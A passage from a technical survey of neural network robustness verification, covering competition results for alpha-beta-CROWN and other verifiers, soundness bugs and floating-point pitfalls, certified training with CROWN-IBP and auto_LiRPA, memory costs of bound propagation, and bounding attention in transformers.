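SuperSimple, a baseline included by the organisers, gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN, then α-CROWN, and then stops. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. On a malware classification benchmark, it proved 120 instances against α,β-CROWN's 121, so branch and bound was almost unnecessary there. On CIFAR-100, it proved none against α,β-CROWN's 127. Part of this contrast arises because the CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that plain CROWN can certify.

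The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, including that one. The team also tuned the program's settings, as the rules allow. The ranking therefore shows what experts can achieve with each program on these benchmarks, and other users may get different results on other networks.

### What remained unsolved

α,β-CROWN left 209 regular instances without a correct answer. All but four of these came from seven benchmarks:

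| Benchmark | Networks | Average time limit | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | Small vision transformers | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| CIFAR-100 | Residual networks | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| CORA | Fully connected image classifiers | 30 s | 25 | 127 | 28 |
| TinyImageNet | Residual network | 100 s | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Challenging Certified Training | Convolutional networks | 360 s | 27 | 11 | 22 |
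| Traffic signs | Binarised networks | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| YOLO | Simplified object detector | 300 s | 66 | 0 | 6 |

The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the perturbation is only 1/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Network size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for a network with 138 million parameters. Some of those instances allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most neurons stable. No program proved any instance for the traffic-sign networks, whose weights or activations are restricted to −1 and 1.

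More time doesn't settle every instance. For the certified-training benchmark, its proposer first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left 2,994 of the 60,000 instances undecided. On CIFAR-10 with perturbations of 2/255, it certified 66.0% of the images for one network and left 6.6% undecided. For a wider version, it certified 60.3% and left 14.3% undecided. The true share of robust images is therefore between 66.0% and 72.6% for the first network and between 60.3% and 74.6% for the wider one. These ranges overlap, so the wider network could be more robust even though fewer of its images were certified.

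### False proofs

On the vision transformers, a program called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. No other program had a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full points. This doesn't establish that all 200 proofs are correct, because the benchmark's creators had removed images for which a strong attack found a counterexample. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. In 2023, a verifier called Marabou also reported proofs for the entire benchmark, but the result later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

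A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it. Verifiers usually claim a proof without providing anything that another program could check, so the competition largely relies on other verifiers to find errors. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) addressed this by training networks to have known counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss. Several of these researchers also work on α,β-CROWN.

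They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen points but resist attacks everywhere else in the surrounding balls. They then attacked the networks with thousands of gradient steps from many starting points, and kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that the attacks failed to find. In the two networks they examined more closely, the counterexamples were typically less than 0.001 from a correctly classified point, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of the 206 balls must be wrong.

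Three of the four verifiers they tested did so:

| Verifier | False proofs | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformer |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | – |
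| PyRAT | 0 | – |

The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from auto_LiRPA, the software library they use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of an image with its average, and the library assumed that the window always moves by its own width. When a network used overlapping windows, the library computed bounds for the wrong function without warning. Zhou and colleagues sent their test cases to the library's developers, who fixed the error, and both verifiers adopted the fix. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in their program's interaction with the quadratic programming part of Gurobi, a commercial solver, but nobody had identified the exact cause. The 2024 version of Marabou doesn't support vision transformers, so its error-free result covers fewer networks.

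The mathematics behind CROWN did not cause the pooling error. The shared cause also shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence that a result is correct if they use the same code. But the false proofs affected few of the 26 networks, and α,β-CROWN produced none on the plain convolutional and fully connected ones. The test networks are tiny, with at most 75 inputs, so bugs that appear only in larger networks could go unnoticed.

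The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark with 60 instances. α,β-CROWN proved 14 of them and found counterexamples for 45, more than any other program. It received its only penalty of the competition on the remaining instance. Ladner and colleagues list the true answer to that instance as unknown and don't explain the penalty. They count missing counterexamples together with incorrect answers, so the penalty doesn't necessarily mean a false proof.

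A more thorough remedy is to make verifiers output proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Some verifiers can already do this, and the organisers call it a long-term goal for the competition. The proof would still have to describe the network correctly. If the verifier and the checker made the same wrong assumption about pooling windows, the checker would accept a false proof.

### Floating-point errors and the deployed program

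*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) showed that rounding can invalidate a guarantee even when the verifier has no bugs. It produced adversarial images for robustly trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks where a complete verifier had claimed none existed. It also made CROWN give wrong results, but only by changing the network's architecture or weights.

The competition has the same difficulty when it checks counterexamples. A point very close to the decision boundary can count as a violation on one computer but not on another. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that met the constraints within a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same instance could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers compute the network's output themselves with fixed software. If the output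 meets its constraints only within 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but can't be used to penalise a program that reported a proof.

This compromise seems to have mattered at least once. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 34 of the 50 instances in an adaptive cruise control benchmark, and Vibecheck reported counterexamples for 17. That makes 51 results, so the two tools must have contradicted each other on at least one instance, yet neither received a penalty.

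*No Soundness in the Real World* shows that the order of additions can matter as well as the precision. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 when a computer works from left to right, because it can't represent 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. Reordering the sum as 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. A verifier that uses the second order, with careful rounding, returns the interval [1, 1], which contains the exact answer but not the 0 that a program using the first order would output. The order can change with the processor, software library or batch size, and on parallel hardware it may change from one run to the next.

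The study tested whether verifiers could detect altered versions of an MNIST network whose behaviour depended on the numerical precision or on the order of additions. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. The study ran ten verifier configurations, including β-CROWN at two precisions and GCP-CROWN, on the first 100 test images. All ten detected the easiest order-dependent version but missed the precision-dependent version and the hardest order-dependent one, although the hardest one's hidden behaviour never appeared in the eight environments the study tried. DeepPoly detected the version of intermediate difficulty, but β-CROWN and GCP-CROWN did not. The study attributes such successes to luck, since DeepPoly has no general guarantee either.

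These networks were built to deceive, so the results don't show that rounding often changes the decisions of ordinary networks. The risk is greatest when the network comes from an untrusted source. For a network trained in-house, rounding is unlikely to invalidate a certificate with a comfortable margin, but this is a judgement about the network that the verifier has not proved.

The study offers no finished solution, but it shows that bound propagation would be sound for a deployed program if the program always performed its operations in the same order and the verifier matched its order, precision and rounding. This requires detailed knowledge of the deployment and rules out hardware that reorders operations unpredictably. Another possibility is fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding errors have known limits. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* similarly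 suggests quantised networks, which calculate with integers. PyRAT's developers say it remains sound under floating-point arithmetic when run on an ordinary processor, but the study did not test PyRAT.

### Trading certainty for tightness

Some methods deliberately give up the deterministic guarantee. For example, Marzari and colleagues tighten the bounds probabilistically, using pre-activation intervals estimated from random inputs. A rare input may fall outside these intervals. That may be acceptable when failures arise by chance, but it is less reassuring against an attacker, who looks for the rare inputs that sampling misses.

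VNN-COMP doesn't separate such results from proofs. One participant, SobolBox, samples a network's outputs, searches for their extremes and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound". SobolBox received credit for 204 proofs in 2026, with two incorrect results overall. Guessing that a property holds raises a tool's expected score if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The penalty for a wrong guess applies only if someone has a valid counterexample.

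## auto_LiRPA and training with CROWN bounds

Even complete verifiers often fail on networks not trained to be certifiable. In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) trained a seven-layer convolutional network on attacked CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 35.9% of the test images correctly under strong ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255, but a complete verifier given 1,000 seconds per image certified none of the first ten.

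Unstable neurons cause most of the difficulty. CROWN's upper line is furthest from the ReLU at zero, where the gap is u|l|/(u − l). Wherever the sign rule picks the upper line, the bound can loosen by up to this gap times the absolute value of the neuron's coefficient, and these errors add up. They also widen the pre-activation bounds of later layers, which makes more neurons there unstable.

Certified training changes the weights to reduce these losses. For example, a neuron with pre-activation bounds of −5 and 5 has a gap of 2.5. If training lowers its bias by 4, the bounds become −9 and 1, and the gap shrinks to 0.9. Lowering the bias by 5 instead turns the neuron off throughout the ball and removes the gap.

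### Training on an upper bound of the loss

Classifiers usually learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss. If the correct class leads the other classes by margins m₁, m₂, and so on, this loss is

ln(1 + e^(−m₁) + e^(−m₂) + …).

The loss falls when any margin grows, so computing it from guaranteed lower bounds on the margins gives an upper bound on the loss for every input in the ball. Certified training minimises this upper bound. Suppose a classifier has two classes, the smallest margin in the ball is 2, and the verifier's lower bound on it is −1. The true worst-case loss is ln(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 0.13, but the training loss is ln(1 + e) ≈ 1.31. Gradient descent can reduce the training loss by increasing the true margin or by tightening the bound. Adversarial training uses only the loss at the worst point an attack finds, so it does not directly tighten the bound.

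*Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports that most neurons die during training with interval bounds, meaning they are inactive for every input in the perturbation ball. Dead neurons cause no relaxation error, but they contribute nothing to the decision, which may limit what the network can learn.

The resulting network suits the verifier used in training. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained networks with IBP and verified them with both IBP and CROWN. The table gives the verified error, the percentage of test images for which the verifier could not prove that the network classifies every point in the ball correctly.

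| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Verified with IBP | Verified with CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83 | 7.05 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68 | 65.26 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75 | 60.83 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34 | 82.68 |

CROWN does worse here because of how it chooses lines. A lower line of slope 1 drops to l at the left end of the interval, while IBP's lower limit for an unstable ReLU is 0. The same choice made CROWN's upper bound looser than the interval bound in the two-neuron network. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proves that CROWN is never looser than IBP if it uses suitable lines.

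### CROWN-IBP

Early methods for training with linear relaxations could make training hundreds of times slower. Full CROWN is also too slow: for a network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, it costs roughly 4,000 times as much as an ordinary pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined it with intervals in a method called CROWN-IBP:

1. IBP computes the pre-activation bounds of all hidden layers.
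2. These bounds determine the upper and lower lines for each ReLU.
3. A single backward CROWN pass computes lower bounds on the margins. It carries one row of coefficients per class, so with ten classes it costs about as much as ten ordinary passes.

CROWN-IBP's bounds are usually tighter than IBP's and looser than full CROWN's.

Training can't start at the full radius, because interval bounds on an untrained network are extremely loose. In a layer with 1,000 inputs and random weights of ±1/√1,000, a random change to the inputs keeps about the same size, but the half-width of every interval grows by a factor of 1,000/√1,000, or about 32. Several such layers make the bounds useless, and training with IBP alone often diverges. CROWN-IBP therefore begins with ordinary training and gradually raises the radius from zero, where the bounds are exact.

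Two more settings change along with the radius. The training loss is

κ·L(m) + (1 − κ)·L((1 − β)·m_IBP + β·m_CROWN-IBP),

where L is the cross-entropy loss, m contains the margins on the unaltered image, and the other two terms contain lower bounds on the margins. A weighted average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. For larger radii, β moves from 1 to 0, so training starts with the CROWN-IBP bound and ends with pure intervals. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Zhang and colleagues kept β at 1.

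The value of κ controls how much accuracy the network gives up for certifiability. At 8/255, CROWN-IBP with κ = 0 reached a verified error of 66.94%, compared with 70.81% for the paper's best IBP run on the same architecture. The κ = 0 network had an error of 54.02% on unaltered images. Lowering κ from 1 to 0.5 during training instead reduced this error to 45.47% but raised the verified error to 69.55%.

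### Why looser bounds can train better

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that training with tighter bounds can give worse results than training with looser ones. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST with different bounds, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, and verified each network with the bounds used to train it. Their tightness score measures how much each method can certify on an ordinarily trained network over a range of radii.

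| Bounds | Tightness score | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8 |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7 |
| CROWN-IBP, with β fixed at 1 | 2.15 | 75.4 |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2 |

hBox, a hybrid of intervals and linear bounds, is provably tighter than IBP, so it certifies every image that IBP certifies on the same network. If the optimiser always found the best weights, training with hBox would do at least as well as training with IBP. It does worse, so the tighter bounds must make good weights harder to find.

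Jovanović and colleagues illustrate one reason with the function ReLU(x + w) + 1, where x lies in [−1, 1] and w is a weight that training can change. The true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1. The pre-activation bounds are w − 1 and w + 1, so CROWN's rule gives the lower line slope 0 when w is negative and slope 1 when w is positive. The lower bounds are:

| w | IBP | Fast-Lin | CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
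| −0.1 | 1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.505 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

CROWN's bound falls from 1 to 0 as w crosses zero. The bound is flat when w is just below zero, so its gradient there doesn't reflect the upcoming drop. A large network can have many such jumps.

Fast-Lin's bound is continuous in the weights, but in deeper networks it can depend on them in a very complicated way. If only the first layer's weights change, along a straight line, IBP's bound is piecewise linear, while Fast-Lin's and CROWN's bounds are ratios of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, Jovanović and colleagues derive an upper limit of 60,000 on the degree. The actual degree may be lower, but such functions can have many poor local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

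To test the effect of jumps more directly, they altered IBP. Widening every interval by 1 on each side before each ReLU reduced certified accuracy to 80.0%, and widening it by 5 reduced it to 13.4%, so tightness matters. They then widened the intervals by an amount, at most 1, that jumped as the bounds changed. Certified accuracy was 81.8% with few jumps and 57.0% with very many. They also tried to remove the jumps or the complexity from the tighter methods, but this usually made something else worse, and no modified method outperformed IBP.

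*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* instead smooths the loss by averaging it over small random changes to the weights, which turns each jump into a slope. Too little smoothing leaves the jumps almost intact, and too much also flattens the useful minima. In one comparison, smoothing raised certified accuracy from 90.04% to 91.88% for DeepPoly, which uses nearly the same bounds as CROWN, and lowered it from 91.23% to 90.46% for IBP. With smoothing, DeepPoly, the tighter method, did better than IBP, which supports the view that optimisation is the obstacle, but it beat ordinary IBP training by only 0.65 percentage points.

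Zhang and colleagues had suggested instead that training with linear relaxations over-regularises the network at large radii by keeping its weights too small. Later results support their schedule for β fairly well. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned CROWN-IBP with an automatic search. On CIFAR-10, the best settings ended with β near zero at a radius of 8/255 and higher at 2/255.

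### CROWN on any computational graph

Until 2020, researchers had to derive and program linear bounds separately for each type of architecture. Xu and colleagues automated this with a library, auto_LiRPA, named after linear relaxation based perturbation analysis. The library represents a network as a computational graph, in which each node is an operation and arrows show which results it uses. Software such as PyTorch computes gradients on such a graph by combining a derivative rule for each operation. auto_LiRPA similarly computes linear bounds by combining a bounding rule for each operation.

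In backward mode, auto_LiRPA starts at the output and moves towards the inputs, as CROWN does. If several later operations use a node's result, the library waits for the coefficients from all of them and adds them up before replacing the node. This avoids repeated work and can also tighten the bound. Suppose y = ReLU(x), with x in [−1, 1], and two branches contribute 2y and −3y to the output. Bounding the branches separately, with a lower line of slope 0, gives

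2·0 − 3(0.5x + 0.5) ≥ −3.

Adding the coefficients first leaves −y, which is at least −0.5x − 0.5 and therefore at least −1. This is the true minimum.

Forward mode moves from the inputs to the output and expresses every node's bounds in terms of the inputs. It stores a coefficient for each input at every neuron, which takes a lot of memory for images. Backward mode takes less computation when the network has few outputs, but it also needs pre-activation bounds for the hidden layers. Full CROWN computes these with further backward passes. The hybrid modes use forward mode or IBP for the hidden layers and run backward mode only for the output. IBP plus backward mode generalises CROWN-IBP, and Xu and colleagues recommend it for training because it is the most efficient.

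### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP's backward pass needs one row of coefficients per class, which is a problem for a dataset with 1,000 classes. Loss fusion removes this factor by treating the loss as the output of the graph. Because the loss is a single number, the backward pass needs only one row. The amount of computation is then proportional to that of an ordinary pass, regardless of the number of classes.

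Cross-entropy is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. Because the logarithm is an increasing function, an upper bound on the sum gives an upper bound on the loss. Each exponential is convex, so its chord over the input range is a valid upper line. IBP supplies the range of each margin, and backward mode combines the resulting lines.

Loss fusion can also give a tighter bound. Suppose the correct class leads two others by margins of 2 + x and 2 − x, with x in [−1, 1]. Each margin can fall to 1, but not both at once. The older approach inserts the separate lower bounds into the loss, which gives an upper bound of ln(1 + 2e^(−1)) ≈ 0.55. With loss fusion, the x terms in the lines bounding the two exponentials cancel, and the bound is ln(1 + e^(−1) + e^(−3)) ≈ 0.35, which is the true maximum. Xu and colleagues prove that, given the same bounds on the margins, loss fusion is never looser than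 the older approach.

They measured training times for four architectures on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. With loss fusion, training took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as ordinary training, compared with 1.9 to 3.1 times for IBP. Without loss fusion, training ran out of memory in six of the eight cases, including all four on Tiny ImageNet. The other two took 4.7 and 9.0 times as long as ordinary training.

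### What auto_LiRPA achieved in 2020

A seven-layer convolutional network had the best verified error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 66.62%, slightly below the 66.94% of the original CROWN-IBP. The larger, more modern DenseNet, WideResNet and ResNeXt architectures did worse, with verified errors of 67.57% to 68.25%.

Xu and colleagues also trained a WideResNet on ImageNet images reduced to 64×64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and a radius of 1/255. Its verified error was 91.27%, so it was certified correct on fewer than 9% of the images. It misclassified 83.77% even without an attack. An earlier IBP model had a slightly higher verified error of 93.87%. Training with linear bounds was therefore feasible at this scale, but the classifier was far too inaccurate for practical use.

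The library also allowed experiments on classifying the sentiment of sentences in which an attacker could replace up to six words with synonyms. A linear bound is a sum with one term per word, so an algorithm can find its exact minimum by going through the sentence and recording the lowest total reachable with each number of replacements. For an ordinarily trained transformer with an accuracy of 82.0%, IBP certified 0.6% of the sentences, and forward mode followed by backward mode certified 38.7%. After training with the IBP hybrid, accuracy was 78.5%, a much smaller drop than on images, and certified accuracy was 77.4%, compared with 76.6% after pure IBP training.

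In another experiment, Xu and colleagues perturbed the network's weights instead of its inputs. They minimised an upper bound on the loss over an ℓ2 ball around the current weights, so that small changes to the weights could not increase the loss much. Training this way on small subsets of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, tended to improve test accuracy, especially with very large batches. They note that side effects of the new loss might explain the improvement.

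Researchers still use this approach. For example, *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) uses auto_LiRPA to train a ResNet-18 with CROWN-IBP on CIFAR-10. The radius rises from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data.

### The cost of certifiability

Newer methods usually combine interval bounds with adversarial training. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises a weighted average of the loss on attacked images and the IBP loss, while SABR computes interval bounds only for a small box around an adversarial example. Their training losses are no longer guaranteed upper bounds on the worst-case loss, but the final certificates are still sound because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole ball.

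*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) trains a "teacher" network adversarially, then trains a second network of the same architecture to match the teacher's predictions while minimising the IBP loss. Verified with α,β-CROWN, the second network has a certified accuracy of 35.84% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the highest among the ReLU networks in the paper's comparison.

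These are the accuracies, in percent, of networks for this setting. The first four rows use similar seven-layer convolutional networks.

| Network | Without attack | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.3 | – | – |
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.6 | 42.0 | about 0 |
| auto_LiRPA, 2020 | 46.3 | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Melis and colleagues, 2026 | 53.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
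| SortNet | 54.8 | – | 40.4 |

The best ReLU network trained for certifiability is thus about 38 percentage points less accurate on unperturbed inputs than the same architecture trained normally. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) reports even higher accuracy for larger, normally trained models, with 95.2% for a Wide-ResNet and 97.9% for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet.

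A better verifier could raise the 2026 network's certified accuracy by at most 0.85 percentage points, the gap between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack. The teacher is more accurate both with and without an attack, but the verifier can't certify its higher accuracy under attack.

SortNet, which does better, is a Lipschitz network. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes such methods as the undisputed leaders in this setting. Extra training data can also help. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) used artificially generated images to improve on the best earlier deterministic result by 1.39 percentage points. If that earlier result was SortNet's, the new one was about 41.8%.

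Progress on ReLU networks at radius 8/255 has been slow. Kaulen and colleagues compared methods across many combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy, and found that well-tuned IBP and CROWN-IBP were still competitive at this radius. They also found that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images. When they tuned on separate images, the results were consistently worse, so many published accuracies are probably somewhat too high.

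Certified training loses much less accuracy with smaller perturbations and easier tasks. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the method of Melis and colleagues has 79.2% accuracy and 65.1% certified accuracy. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the figures are 98.9% and 94.0%, while ordinary training of the same architecture gives 99.5% accuracy.

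## Transformers and ImageNet-size networks

CROWN can fail on a large network in two ways. It may run out of memory or time before producing a bound, or it may return a bound too loose to prove anything. A bigger computer helps only with the first problem.

### How much memory the coefficients need

To bound a layer, CROWN propagates one row of coefficients per neuron backward through the network. Each row has an entry for every neuron in the layer that the backward pass has reached, so bounding n neurons in terms of n others takes n² coefficients, or 4n² bytes in 32-bit precision.

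| Layer | Neurons | Memory for all rows at once |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, as in the 2018 MNIST networks | 1,024 | 4 MB |
| 64 channels of 32×32 positions | 65,536 | 17 GB |
| 64 channels of 112×112 positions | 802,816 | 2.6 TB |

These figures are for one set of coefficients, but CROWN keeps separate sets for the upper and lower bounds. The graphics processor that α,β-CROWN used in the 2026 competition has 24 GB of memory, so it could not hold both sets even for the middle row of the table. Doubling the width and height of an image quadruples the neurons in each convolutional layer and multiplies the memory needed by 16.

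The number of weights matters much less. A 3×3 convolution between two layers of 64 channels has 36,864 weights, whatever the size of the image, so CROWN can run out of memory on a network with few weights. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* reports that CROWN needed more than 12 GB of memory to verify a single CIFAR-10 image on a four-layer convolutional network.

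### Ways to reduce the memory

The simplest remedy is to process the rows in batches, since they don't depend on each other. With 1,000 rows at a time, the layer of 802,816 neurons needs 3.2 GB. Batching changes neither the bounds nor the total amount of arithmetic. Each row takes roughly one backward pass through the earlier layers, so a computer that does 1,000 passes per second would need over 13 minutes for this layer on one image.

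A verifier can also skip neurons that interval bounds already show to be stable, since tighter bounds would not improve their lines. If only 5% of the 65,536 neurons are unstable, the rows take 0.9 GB instead of 17 GB. However, in the 2021 paper, more than 95% of the neurons in an ordinarily trained network were unstable. Skipping therefore saves the most memory on networks trained with interval bounds, which are already easier to verify.

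In a convolutional network, most of the coefficients are zero at first. A neuron depends on a patch of 3×3 positions in 64 channels, or 576 values, one 3×3 convolution back. Storing only the coefficients for these values takes 151 MB for a layer of 65,536 neurons, with no loss of tightness. But the patch becomes two positions wider with each further layer, and after 16 layers it covers the 32×32 image. Fully connected and attention layers have no such patches.

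The remaining option is to use bounds that take less computation for the hidden layers, as CROWN-IBP does, and run a backward pass only for the output. This saves the most memory and time, but the wider pre-activation bounds make every later linear bound looser.

### Linear bound propagation

The 2021 paper proposes a compromise called linear bound propagation (LBP). For each neuron, LBP stores one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of the network's input. To bound the next layer, it substitutes the stored bounds from the previous layer and goes back no further. The number of steps therefore grows linearly with the number of layers, rather than quadratically as in full CROWN.

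The memory needed is now proportional to the size of the input times the size of the widest layer. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values and a layer of 65,536 neurons, that is 0.8 GB instead of 17 GB. The saving is smaller for ImageNet because the input is large too. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, so a layer of 802,816 neurons still takes 483 GB.

LBP loses some of the cancellation that makes CROWN tight. Suppose a = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1, and the next layer passes two copies of a to an output that subtracts one from the other. The output is always 0. CROWN works backward to a, where the coefficients sum to 0, so its bound is exactly 0. LBP replaces each copy with linear bounds before the subtraction. It then subtracts the upper line, 0.5x + 0.5, from the lower line, 0, which gives a lower bound of −1.

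On an ordinarily trained MNIST classifier, the average times per image were:

| Method | Time per image |
|---|---|
| IBP | 0.006 s |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.011 s |
| LBP | 0.027 s |
| LBP for hidden layers, CROWN for the output | 0.032 s |
| CROWN | 0.25 s |

With the usual slope rule, LBP, like CROWN, can give looser bounds than IBP, but not if every unstable ReLU has a lower line of slope 0. On a large CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, the average lower bound on the margin was 2.13 with IBP and about −246,000 with LBP under the usual rule. Slope 0 raised the LBP bound to 2.13, but the verified error then fell only from 70.10% to 70.05%. Full CROWN took about half an hour per image on the same network, running on a CPU because the GPU had too little memory.

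### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of vectors, one for each token, which may be a word or a patch of an image. Its attention layers let the tokens exchange information. Each token produces a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. For a given token, the layer computes a score for every token j,

s_j = q·k_j/√d,

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

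a_j = e^(s_j)/(e^(s_1) + … + e^(s_K)).

The result is the weighted average a₁v₁ + … + a_K v_K.

In the networks of the earlier sections, each layer multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights, which is a linear operation. An attention layer multiplies uncertain values by each other, once in q·k_j and again in a_j v_j. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, gave the first method for bounding such layers. If x is at least l_x and y is at least l_y, then (x − l_x)(y − l_y) can't be negative. Multiplying this out gives a plane below the product:

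xy ≥ l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y.

A similar argument gives a plane above it.

The error of the lower plane is (x − l_x)(y − l_y), and its maximum is the product of the two interval widths. With x and y both between −1 and 1, the plane is −x − y − 1. At x = y = 1 it gives −3, while the true product is 1. Doubling both intervals quadruples the largest error, whereas doubling a ReLU's interval only doubles its largest error. A score is the sum of d such products, so their errors also add up.

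Softmax then combines exponentials, a sum and a division. Shi and colleagues bound each exponential and the reciprocal of the sum with lines, then use the planes for the product. The resulting intervals become the inputs to the next attention layer, where wider intervals cause larger errors.

### The first results for transformers

Shi and colleagues tested their method on transformers that classify the sentiment of sentences from Yelp reviews and from SST, a set of film-review sentences. The models had up to three layers. From the layer widths, each layer has about half a million weights. The perturbation moves the vector of one word within a ball. The table shows the average ℓ2 radii on Yelp, for ten sentences per model:

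| Layers | Intervals | CROWN-based method | Nearest word that changes the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 0.00000022 | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 0.00000000071 | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The last column comes from trying every word in the vocabulary, so it is an upper limit on the true safe radius. This limit barely changes as the network gets deeper, but the certified radius falls from 48% to 7% of the limit. On SST, it falls from 69% to 29%. The radius certified by interval bounds shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each added layer.

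Shi and colleagues also had to make the models easier to verify. They removed the part of layer normalisation that divides by the standard deviation, which reduced accuracy only slightly. They left out large pretrained models such as BERT because existing methods could not bound them tightly.

Verification was slow even at this size because every output position of an attention layer depends on every input position, so a fully backward pass needs a matrix for each pair. The method avoids this by passing bounds forward through attention layers, in terms of the perturbed words only, and backward through the rest. On Yelp models with a quarter of the width, this took 26 seconds per bound, compared with 140 for the fully backward pass, and the average radius was 0.946 instead of 0.947. Passing bounds forward through every layer took 12 seconds but reduced the average radius to 0.599.

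The certified radii also measured how much each word mattered. In 100 SST sentences, the words with the smallest radius were usually emotionally loaded, and those with the largest were almost always neutral. Gradients separated the two groups less well.

### Better planes for products

The plane of Shi and colleagues touches the product along two edges of the rectangle of possible inputs. There is an equally valid plane that touches it along the other two:

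xy ≥ u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y.

For x and y between −1 and 1, the plane x + y − 1 is a lower bound on the product xy. It is exact at x = y = 1 but 4 too low at x = y = −1. Averaging it with the other lower plane, −x − y − 1, gives the constant −1, which is at most 2 too low.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, let the verifier choose the mix. They write the higher of two planes P and Q as

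max(P, Q) = P + ReLU(Q − P),

which turns the choice into the familiar problem of finding a lower line for a ReLU. A slope of 0 gives P, a slope of 1 gives Q, and any slope between them gives a valid mixture. The verifier can pick the slope with CROWN's area rule or improve it by gradient ascent, as α-CROWN does.

They tested this on sentiment classifiers with up to six layers and on TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers. The perturbation was an ℓ1 ball around one word. Optimised slopes increased the largest certified radius by a factor of up to 3.6 on the six-layer models and up to about 2.7 on TinyBERT. There was almost no difference on one-layer models for SST. The gain grows with depth because tighter bounds in one layer also tighten the bounds in later layers. These factors are the best cases among 140 tasks per model, and they measure the improvement over Shi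 and colleagues' method, not how close the new radii are to the true ones.

### Vertex-CROWN and exact softmax bounds

*Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification* (2023) derives tighter curved bounds on the softmax and uses their tangent planes as linear bounds. On three MNIST networks with attention, these linear bounds verified significantly more of the 500 test images than earlier ones did.

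Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, avoid relaxing the softmax at all. When the backward pass reaches it, each weight a_j has a coefficient c_j, and the verifier needs the smallest possible value of

c₁a₁ + … + c_K a_K

when each score can lie anywhere in its own interval. This is a weighted average of the coefficients. To make it small, the tokens with low coefficients should have the highest scores they can, and the tokens with high coefficients the lowest.

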